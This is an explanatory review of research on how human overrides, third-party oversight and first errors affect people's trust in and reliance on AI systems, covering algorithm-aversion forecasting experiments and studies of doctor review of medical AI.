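# Human Intervention, First Errors and User Trust in AI

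## What trust, intervention and a first error mean, and how they are measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system whose mistakes could harm them. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because some people follow a system that is wrong, while others refuse one that would have served them well. Two recurring claims are that people trust an AI system more when a human can step in and change what it does, and that trust falls sharply the first time a user sees the system fail. Testing these claims requires defining their terms, because "trust" can mean an answer on a questionnaire or a decision to use the system, and the human who can step in may be the user or somebody else.

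### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. This willingness is based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

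That last condition matters for human intervention. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a coworker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal. The employee appears to trust the coworker, but he is taking little risk. Similarly, people who choose an AI system more often once they can overrule it may trust it no more than before. They may simply have less to lose. Mayer and colleagues also suggest that strong controls can keep trust from growing, since people may attribute good behaviour to the controls.

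Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour of choosing the system, following its advice or leaving it running. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because time pressure, effort and confidence in one's own skill also play a part.

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on software, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust is a response to another's goodwill or commitments, which a program lacks. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) accept that this may be correct but point out that users behave as if they can trust AI. In one preprint they review, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is enough to justify using the word "trust" in a study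 of what users think and do.

Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can differ. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI systems ("It's terrible at math") but used them anyway ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option"). Suppose such a student copies a chatbot's answers into her maths homework. Her reliance is high, but her trust is low, because she would not risk her grade on the chatbot if she had any alternative. The chatbot's trustworthiness for this task depends on how many of the problems it solves correctly. If she believes that it gets six in ten right and it gets nine, she trusts it too little. Her trust would be calibrated if she expected nine. Everett and colleagues add that how trustworthy a system seems can differ from how trustworthy it is, so a chatbot could improve without the student noticing, or seem better to her when it hasn't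 changed.

Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for users who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A student who copies everything from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten will get a good mark without showing that she can tell which answers are correct.

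### Why a questionnaire and a behavioural measure can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am confident in the system". Everett and colleagues list a dozen such scales, from 3 items to 40, and note that many of them mix trust itself with opinions about what the system can do. One 16-item scale has a section on user autonomy, with the item "I feel in control when operating the various functions". If a study gave users an override and then measured trust on that scale, the score would rise partly because the scale counts feeling in control as trust.

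Behavioural measures avoid this problem but have others. The most common is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the AI's suggestion. If users decide both before and after seeing the suggestion, researchers can also compute a switch rate, which is how often users who at first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) collected all of these from the same people. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed data from 298. Each participant played a worker in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately, while the others had to give their own answer first. Some also saw an explanation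 of the prediction. Participants weren't told during the task whether their decisions were correct. Afterwards, they filled in a trust questionnaire on a five-point scale.

Reported trust averaged 3.22, slightly above neutral, and participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases. Reported trust had a correlation of only .25 with each of the two behavioural measures, the agreement rate and the switch rate, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Those two measures correlated much more strongly with each other, at .70.

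This is partly because agreement need not involve trust. If a participant thinks a student will drop out and then reads that the AI predicts the same, they agree with the AI without deferring to it. Such a participant can have a high agreement rate and still think poorly of the system.

Some of the gap may also be noise. If participants had an independent 73% chance of agreeing in each of the 15 cases, chance alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the observed 12.5. This noise weakens the agreement rate's correlation with anything measured separately, such as a questionnaire, so .25 probably understates the real link between attitude and behaviour. The switch rate comes from the same decisions and shares their noise, which may partly explain why it correlates so closely with the agreement rate.

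Besides the correlation, two other results support treating reported trust and reliance as distinct. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. Having to answer first increased overreliance but had no general effect on reported trust. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found instead that answering first reduced overreliance, and the stakes in the support office were imaginary. The result still shows that a change to the workflow can alter how much people rely on the AI without a matching change in the trust they report.

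Everett and colleagues report elsewhere that stated trust and behaviour can differ in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it. Others call AI moral advisers less trustworthy than human ones, yet revise their judgements about as much after hearing from either. Findings about "trust" therefore need to be reported with the measure used.

### User override and third-party oversight

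A user override is the user's power to change, reject or stop what the system does. The student has one because she can rework any problem herself. In third-party oversight, another person reviews the output and can change it before it affects the user. For example, a doctor might check an AI's reading of a scan before the patient hears the result.

An override protects users only if they notice that something is wrong and know what to do about it. Oversight by a doctor requires no skill from the patient, but the patient then depends on the doctor as well as on the AI. If a patient's trust score rises when they learn that a doctor will check the scan, the increase may be trust in the doctor, which a questionnaire about "the system" can't easily separate from trust in the AI.

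Overrides also differ from one another. Spillner and colleagues repeat a distinction from earlier work between an AI that advises and an AI that a human supervises. Advice has no effect until the user adopts it. A supervised system acts by itself while the human watches for anomalies, and it carries on unless the human intervenes.

Having the power to intervene is also different from using it. Lee and See open their review with two crews who could have taken over and did not. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it crashed, because they trusted the autopilot. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.

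A low number of interventions is hard to interpret because the system may have been right every time, or the user may have stopped checking. An unused override can still matter if knowing about it makes people more willing to start using the system. An experiment that only compares people with and without an override measures the effect of having one. Researchers need separate data to determine whether anyone used it, and used it well.

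### How far one error should move a rational observer

A first error is the first mistake a user notices, whether or not the system erred before. Some loss of trust afterwards is reasonable. Accounts of algorithm aversion (the preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs at least as well) often describe this loss as excessive. That claim requires a standard for how much trust users should lose.

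Suppose a user expects a system to be right 98% of the time. The more firmly the user holds this expectation, the less one error should lower it. Someone who has watched the system for weeks has better grounds for a firm expectation than someone who read the number in an advertisement. Statisticians often represent such a belief by a Beta distribution, a curve over all the accuracies the system might have. Its two parameters work like counts of imagined past successes and errors. Beta(49, 1) and Beta(4.9, 0.1) both represent an expectation of 98%, but the first is equivalent to 50 past trials and the second to only five.

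Updating is then a matter of adding to the counts. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, give the rule for a user who starts with expectation p, worth S trials, and then sees c correct outputs and f failures:

new expectation = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

After a single error the 50-trial user stands at 49/51 and the five-trial user at 4.9/6.

| Worth of the initial 98% | After one error | After ten further correct outputs |
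|---|---|---|
| 50 past trials, Beta(49, 1) | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| 5 past trials, Beta(4.9, 0.1) | 81.7% | 93.1% |

Under the rule, someone whose confidence was based on little evidence should lower it by 16 points after one mistake, so a large first drop does not prove bias.

The same is true of a slow recovery. Under the rule, an error lowers the expectation by p/(S + 1), while a correct output raises it by (1 − p)/(S + 1). At 98%, an error moves the expectation 49 times as far as a correct output does. Both users need 49 further correct outputs to return to 98%, because the number does not depend on S.

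The order of successes and errors doesn't affect the user's final belief, because the formula uses only the totals c and f, but it does affect the beliefs along the way. If the five-trial user sees the error first, the expectation falls about 16 points, from 98% to 81.7%, and then climbs to 93.1% after ten correct outputs. If the ten correct outputs come first, the expectation rises to 99.3%, and the error then lowers it about 6 points to the same 93.1%. An experimenter who asks about trust right after the error will therefore find that early errors reduce trust more, even among perfectly rational users. A fair test for an order effect compares beliefs after everyone has seen the same totals.

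The benchmark describes beliefs about accuracy, but reliance can change much more abruptly than those beliefs. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk when trust exceeds the perceived risk. A user who requires at least 97% accuracy stops using the system after a small drop in expected accuracy, from 98% to 96.1%.

To apply the benchmark to real people, researchers need to know how much weight each person's expectation carries, S. They can ask in advance what the person would believe after one error. If the answer is q, then S equals q/(p − q). Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 participants questions of this kind. The participants then worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials each, and reported after every trial how accurate they expected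 it to be. On average they underreacted, with their beliefs moving in the right direction at about half the rate the rule prescribes.

The average combines reports that changed with many that did not. When Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data, 67.3% of the reports had not changed at all after feedback. Among the rest, the change was close to the benchmark. They warn against concluding that most people failed to learn, because rounding produces the same pattern. The warning is reasonable because, for the 50-trial user above, one correct output should add only 0.04 of a percentage point, which is too small a change to bother reporting.

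The rule also assumes that errors are independent, equally serious and always noticed. Errors are not independent when they share a cause. A chatbot that gets one integral wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a student is right to lower her expectations for integrals by more than the formula prescribes, and for spelling by less. Users do not keep their expectations for different tasks completely separate. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

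Errors also differ in what they reveal about a system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people gave lower accuracy ratings or estimates after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. This can be sound reasoning, since a system that fails at easy tasks will probably fail at hard ones. The AI's confidence matters in a similar way. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants with an overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust more after wrong answers than after right ones, with fitted learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the same failure of an automated aid reduced trust more when the final outcome of the task was bad, which is harder to defend as reasoning about accuracy.

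The least realistic assumption is that users notice every error. The AI in Spillner and colleagues' study made four mistakes, but participants got no feedback during the task, so anyone who missed all four never experienced a first error that could affect their trust. Users who take a wrong output for a correct one will even raise their expectations of the system when they should lower them. Users also sometimes mistake a correct but surprising output for an error. Some researchers therefore study expectation violation, the mismatch between what a user expected and what they judge the system to have given, whether or not the system was wrong.

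## Forecasters who may adjust an algorithm's predictions

Much of the evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can override it comes from one series of forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They had found earlier that people often reject a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it beats the human alternative. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. Their working paper contains four experiments. The shorter published version (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) keeps three of them in the main text and no longer claims that an override makes people more tolerant of errors.

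### The task and the choice

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles that 20 real American high-school students had reached on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. They could also use a statistical model that analysts had built from the records of thousands of students. The model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told participants that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

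Participants earned $5 if their forecasts missed by no more than 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error. Someone who matched the model's usual accuracy would earn $2, and someone who missed by more than 25 percentiles on average would earn nothing.

Before the first forecast, most participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. In the can't-change condition, people who chose the model had to accept every forecast unchanged. In the adjust-by-10 condition, they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the change-10 condition, they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked. People who turned the model down did not see its forecasts. A fourth group, in the use-freely condition, did not have to make this choice. They saw the model's forecast for every student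 and could follow it or ignore it.

Only 32% chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 76% in the adjust-by-10 condition and 73% in the change-10 condition.

In the second study, 1,040 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from each in 2011, with the help of a model that missed by 4.3 ranks on average. The third study returned to forecasting test scores, this time with 816 online workers, and varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. Bonuses followed a similar sliding scale but were much smaller, at most $0.60 in the second study and $0.50 in the third.

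| Study | Chose a model they could not change | Chose a model they could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any ten forecasts freely) |
| 2: airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any ten forecasts freely) |
| 3: test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |

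The most surprising result came from the third study, where people chose a model they could adjust by at most 2 percentiles about as often as one they could adjust by 10. The smaller limit gives a forecaster almost no influence. If the model misses a student by 17 percentiles, the best possible correction still leaves a miss of 15. With roughly 200 people in each condition, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but the option to adjust forecasts clearly kept most of its appeal even when the limit was five times smaller. Participants did not use the full adjustment allowed, moving the forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three limits.

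### How well the effect has held up

The gap of more than 40 points in the first study is probably larger than the usual effect. In the second and third studies it was 21 to 30 points, mainly because more people accepted the fixed model.

A replication by other researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), found a gap of similar size. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 280 people recruited online. Participants predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average, and the scheme hired out 190 in an average hour. When participants could not change the forecasts, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

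Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether understanding the model made people more willing to accept it. Half the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or wind speed, raised or lowered the model's forecast. Among those who had a choice, 63.9% of the people who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts appeared only once, before the choice, and the researchers did not check whether anyone studied them. Still, being able to make small changes to the forecasts affected people's choices more than seeing the charts did.

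Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, another site for recruiting participants. They reported difficulties in reproducing the effect and only partly confirmed it. They also tested giving people control over how the model was made. Letting people choose the algorithm that would learn from the data reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them choose which facts it would use did not. People who had control over both the making of the model and its forecasts were no more willing to use it than people who had one kind of control.

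The effect therefore appears in several tasks and groups, but it is more reliable in some than in others. All these participants were students or online workers with at most a few dollars at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues noted that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative.

### Whether choosing the model means trusting it

The override raised the share of participants who chose the model from 32% to 76%, without a matching change in what they thought of it. Participants in the first three studies also rated their confidence in the model and estimated how far its forecasts had missed, and Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the conditions on these measures.

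One reason is that the two groups had different choices. In the can't-change condition, a participant who picked the model gave up her own judgement completely. In the other conditions, she could combine her judgement with the model's forecasts. Suppose she expects to miss by 16 percentiles on her own, by 17.5 with the model alone, and by 15 if she corrects the model's forecast. She will reject the fixed model and accept the adjustable one, although her opinion of the model is the same in both cases.

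The wish to combine two sources of information cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who cared only about that would find a smaller override much less attractive and see little value in a correction of 2 percentiles. The third study suggests that many people want some say in the result regardless of how much it helps. The wording may also have contributed. In the first study, the fixed option was to "use only" the model's estimates, which sounds more final than the adjustable option of changing them "if need be".

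Neither explanation requires people to trust the model more in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because people who can override it may just feel less exposed to its mistakes. In the third study, that feeling had little basis, since someone who could change a forecast by only 2 percentiles was almost as exposed as someone who could not change it at all.

The power to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant with no special expertise. They told both groups that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's forecasts from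 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly. People seem reluctant to commit to forecasts other than their own if they can't change them. This reluctance lowers the use of algorithms, but it is not a preference for humans over machines, since more people in this experiment chose the model than the person, whether or not they could adjust the forecasts.

A more direct test lets people choose between an algorithm and an equally accurate human. Sele and Chugunova (2024) did this in *Putting a human in the loop*, using the same test-score task and statistical model. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another participant. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected estimates so that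 the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles for any student. In the delegation condition, the chosen source's estimate became the participant's prediction without changes. In the human-in-the-loop condition, participants could change the estimate as much as they wanted.

Participants picked the algorithm in 66% of their choices without an override, and the share was 7 percentage points higher with one. The increase is far smaller than in the earlier experiments because the alternative in Zurich was a human whose estimates participants could also adjust. The override therefore made both options more attractive and could shift the choice only if it mattered more for the algorithm. There is some evidence that it did, but it may be weaker than the reported p-value of .01 suggests. That value is about what a test would give if all 1,168 choices had come from different people, but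 each person made four.

Sele and Chugunova also asked participants at the end how confident they were in their submitted predictions. Those with an override rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, and those without one at 41. The difference held whichever source they had used. Submitted predictions included participants' own judgement only when they had an override. The ratings therefore show that people feel surer of a result they helped to produce, not that they trust the algorithm more.

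### Whether an override protects confidence after errors

In the studies described so far, people chose a source before they learned how well it had done. In Study 4 of the working paper, participants chose again after learning this, so that study comes closest to testing whether an override softens the effect of errors.

In this study, 818 online workers predicted test scores in two rounds of ten. The researchers assigned each person a method for the first round. About half, the model-only group, saw the model's forecasts and had to accept them. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and another quarter could change the forecasts freely. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how satisfied they were with their method and how confident they were that it had performed well.

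Next, they learned how far their ten forecasts had missed on average and how much money they had earned. Everyone saw that their forecasts had been off, since even the most accurate participant had missed by an average of 9.2 percentiles. They then gave the same two ratings to three methods: the model alone, their own forecasts alone, and a model they could adjust. Finally, they chose one of these for the second round.

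Before the feedback, the model-only group was clearly less satisfied than the others and slightly less confident, though the difference in confidence could have been due to chance. After the feedback, its satisfaction and confidence both fell significantly, while neither fell significantly in the groups with an override. Yet the model-only group had made the most accurate forecasts, by a small margin. In the working paper, Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that an override makes people more tolerant of errors.

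Dietvorst and colleagues left these ratings out of the main text of the published version. In a footnote, they explain that the second set of ratings differed from the first in two ways: participants had received feedback, and they now saw two additional methods. Someone in the model-only group first rated her method by itself, then next to a version of the same model that she could adjust. Her own method may have looked worse by comparison, even if the feedback had no effect on her. Someone who already had the adjustable model instead compared it with two methods that turned out to be less popular. The study had no control group that rated all three methods without feedback, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the comparison.

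Another reason to doubt that the errors alone caused the drop is that participants were told from the start that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Someone who believed this should hardly have changed her opinion of the model after ten forecasts that missed by about that much. Perhaps many participants had not taken in the number, or their earnings disappointed them. The model-only group earned an average of 19 cents out of a possible 50.

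The choices for the second round are easier to interpret than the ratings because they were binding. In every group, more than 80% of people chose to use the model in some way, and the adjustable model was the most popular option. Among those who had already adjusted forecasts in the first round, a little over half chose to do so again. Another 30% of them chose the model alone, compared with only 12% of the model-only group, so people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more willing to use the model without adjustments.

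This could mean that using an override builds trust in the model, but the people with an override had also tried to forecast test scores themselves and seen how poor the results were. The model-only group had seen only the model's forecasts, so they knew how far the model had missed but not how far they would have missed themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to that group's preference for its own judgement.

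The ratings at the end of the study have the same problem. People who started with an override reported more confidence in the model than in themselves, while those who started without one reported the reverse. Both patterns may reflect what people had learned about their own ability.

Every group in the second round also had an adjustable option, so the round cannot show how many people would have abandoned the model if their only alternative had been to work alone. That comparison is needed to tell whether an override keeps people from leaving after an error. Participants also received a single figure for ten forecasts, whereas users of AI systems usually experience a first error by seeing one particular output turn out wrong. Study 4 is compatible with the idea that an override softens the effect of errors, but it gives little evidence for it.

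### What the adjustments do to accuracy

An override affects accuracy in two opposite ways. It persuades more people to use the model, which helps if the model is better than the forecasts they would otherwise make. But those people then change the model's forecasts, and often make them worse. Suppose that a share u₀ of people use the model when they cannot change it, and a larger share u₁ when they can. Let M be the model's average error, H the average error of people who work alone, and d the error that adjusting adds. The override lowers the average error of the whole group if

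(u₁ − u₀) × (H − M) > u₁ × d

The left side is the gain from wider use, and the right side is the damage from adjusting.

The second round of Study 4 gives rough estimates of forecasting error in the test-score task. People who used the model alone missed by 18.2 percentiles on average, and people who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, and those who could change them freely missed by 20.3. People had chosen their own methods, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each one. If letting people adjust the model raises the share who use it from 32% to 76%, as in Study 1, average error falls as long as the adjustments add less than about 3.6 percentiles of error. Free changes added about 2, and limited ones added nothing. This fits the results of Studies 1 and 3, where people who could adjust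 the model made more accurate forecasts and earned more than people who could not.

In Study 2, 77% of people who could freely change ten forecasts chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could change none, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues give two reasons why choosing the model more often did not improve accuracy. First, people who chose the model moved the ten forecasts they could change by an average of 4.2 ranks, which is a lot given that the model missed by only 4.3. Second, people who turned down a model they could change missed by 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 for those who turned down a model they could not change, perhaps because only the more careless forecasters refuse a model they are free to correct. People who could move each forecast by no more than 5 ranks changed them by an average of 1.8. They were somewhat more accurate than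 the group that could change none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Dietvorst and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of each change. Their advice suits tasks in which the human has no information that the model lacks, but it could do harm elsewhere. They cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, in which experts improved the forecasts when they made large adjustments but not when they made small ones. A planner who knows that a big customer has just cancelled an order needs to make a large change, and a tight limit would prevent it.

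In the bicycle experiment, the gain from wider use of the model was larger than the damage from people's adjustments. Average errors were 128 bicycles for people who could not change the model's forecasts, 110 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100 for those who saw every forecast and could change it freely. But even the last group did worse than the average error of 80 that the researchers had announced for the model. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its forecasts, which Bohlen and colleagues take as a sign that people can find and correct its weaknesses. Luck may explain much of this. Roughly four in ten of the about 165 participants who could adjust the forecasts beat the model, and small random changes would also beat it in a good share of cases.

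In Sele and Chugunova's experiment in Zurich, both sources were equally accurate, so participants could not improve their results by switching to the algorithm, and only the effect of adjusting remained. Predictions missed by 17.4 percentiles when participants had to accept the estimate and by 18.0 when they could change it. This loss is small, but participants failed most clearly on the worst estimates, where adjusting should help most. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the better ones. Their changes were also smaller for the bad estimates (9.6 percentiles) than for the better ones (11.3).

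The participants changed 63% of all estimates, so they were not simply careless, but they had no way to recognise the bad ones. They saw the same nine facts that the model used and never learned a student's real score. If a student with an unpromising profile did brilliantly, the profile was as misleading for the participant as for the model. Many participants nevertheless believed in this kind of supervision. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), participants gave an average answer of 75, and almost a third answered 100.

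People may override algorithms much less often at work than in the laboratory. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and they can confirm or change each assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites earlier findings that officials agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, meaning that about four in five of the inmates it flags as likely to reoffend do not. The high rate of agreement suggests that officials leave many of these false alarms unchanged, but it does not prove this, because the figure covers all assessments and the system may be right about most of the inmates it rates as low risk.

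## Patients and citizens told that a human reviews the AI's decision

Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on AI that helps prepare nursing-care plans in Japan. These plans set out the help that a frail or elderly person receives. Unlike forecasters who can adjust a model's numbers, people receiving care have to rely on somebody else to notice a bad plan. Aoki found that people trusted the AI more when they were assured that "humans are still in the decision loop".

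Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, summarise the finding more narrowly, saying that people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when they knew for certain that the humans would make the decision. Some or all of the increase may therefore be trust in the humans. It is also unclear from this finding whether people need to hear that the human is in charge, or only that a human is involved.

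### Medical advice from a physician, an AI or both

Reis and colleagues' own experiments suggest that mentioning human involvement is not enough. In the first, 1,050 people recruited online read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group read that a physician had written the replies, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had produced them together. All three groups read the same text. ChatGPT had drafted it and a physician had edited and checked it, so only the combined label was accurate.

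On seven-point scales, participants rated the advice as slightly more reliable and slightly more empathetic when they believed that a physician alone had written it. This table gives the differences in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread).

| Rating | Physician above AI | Physician above physician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | 0.26 |

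The combined label did not get higher ratings than the AI label on either scale. With 350 people in each group, the study could have missed a true benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so it does not prove that a physician's involvement adds nothing. But that involvement clearly did not restore ratings to the level of a physician working alone.

The second experiment used the same exchanges with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Reis and colleagues report the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed that AI had played any part in it. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Those with the combined label read that a licensed doctor reviewed every response and could revise it. In this group 22.9% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of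 the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group. This was the only measure of what people did, and the 4.4-point difference between the combined and AI groups, with 410 people in each, could easily be due to chance.

Reis and colleagues found that people prefer a physician without AI, and concluded that the bias against AI advice persists even when physicians supervise it. *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by Langer, Baum and Laux in In-Mind, goes beyond these findings when it cites the paper as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved.

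Some evidence suggests that involving a human makes AI decisions seem fairer and patients more willing to choose care that uses AI. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, although purely human decisions still seemed fairest. In a survey reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits that differed in six features, such as how well the AI performed and whether a clinician was present. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, though the AI's performance mattered more.

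The format may explain part of the difference between this survey and Reis and colleagues' experiments. People who compare two visits side by side can see that only one has a clinician, while people who read a single reply labelled "human + AI" have nothing to compare it with and may notice the AI more than the human. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, participants rated how far they agreed that the source of a diagnosis was an autonomous AI, with lower scores meaning more autonomy. The average score was 2.71 for an autonomous AI, 3.20 for an AI with human involvement and 5.52 for a physician, so participants saw the AI with human involvement as much closer to an autonomous AI than to a physician.

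### How independent the doctor seems

A doctor who reviews an AI's work may examine the patient before consulting the AI, or just read the AI's diagnosis and agree. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients care about the difference. In the first of its two experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye clinic. The doctor always made the final diagnosis. In one version, the doctor examined images of the retina without AI. In another, an AI highlighted features of the images, and in a third it also suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to review.

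On a seven-point scale, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 without AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00, significantly below both other averages. The doctor's power to reject the suggestion therefore did not fully reassure people.

Their written comments help explain why. Many feared that doctors would rely on the AI too much, and one imagined a stressed doctor passing on its recommendation just to get through the work. Some wanted the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

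Schaffernak and colleagues tested this suggestion in a second experiment with 570 people. In some versions the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the images, and in others the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the output. The table gives the average trust for each version, estimated from their statistical model.

| What the AI did | Doctor saw its output with the images | Doctor judged first |
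|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.36 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points when the doctor saw it from the start. When the doctor judged first, the drop was 0.18 points and no longer significant.

This may be why Aoki's assurance raised trust while Reis and colleagues' combined label did not. The assurance put humans in charge of the decision, whereas the label in the second medical-advice experiment described a doctor revising a chatbot's answers, which sounds more like editing than deciding. The studies also differed in country, task and measures, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests both wordings on the same decision.

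A procedure that reassures patients may not protect them, since experiments by Spillner and Buçinca gave conflicting results on whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance. Schaffernak and colleagues measured only how the procedure appears to outsiders.

It is also unclear how much AI a doctor can use before patients object. In the German experiments, using AI to highlight features on an image did not reduce trust. But *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, found that people trusted doctors less even if they used AI only for administration. These doctors scored 3.66 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.88 for doctors whose description did not mention AI. Scores were about the same for doctors who used AI for diagnosis (3.62) or treatment (3.61). People were also less willing to make an appointment with doctors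 who used AI for any of these purposes.

### Differences between medicine, hiring, transport and finance

Most of these results come from medicine, where people may value human involvement more than they do elsewhere. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared four domains in a preregistered survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants read about imaginary decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One randomly chosen group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about automated decisions based on AI. The first group trusted the decisions more in every domain except financial investment.

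"Human involvement" could mean a person who checks a machine's output or one who decides without it. People in Reis and colleagues' experiments rated these two arrangements differently, so the Hungarian result supports the claim that people want humans to take part more strongly than the claim that human review makes them trust an AI.

Investment may be the exception because people see it as a matter of calculation. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people accepted AI more readily for mechanical or data-driven tasks than for those needing judgement or empathy. This fits investment and hiring, but transport is harder to explain, because driving seems more mechanical than choosing an employee. Perhaps people also want a human wherever a mistake could injure them.

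People may also show no preference for humans in finance because they defer to AI about money. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Ramesh and colleagues in which people affected by financial decisions trusted AI too much because they saw it as a higher authority. If so, the lack of preference may reflect poorly calibrated trust.

The preference also varied within the Hungarian sample. AI reduced trust less among people who understood it well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. A national average can therefore hide groups who care little whether a human is involved.

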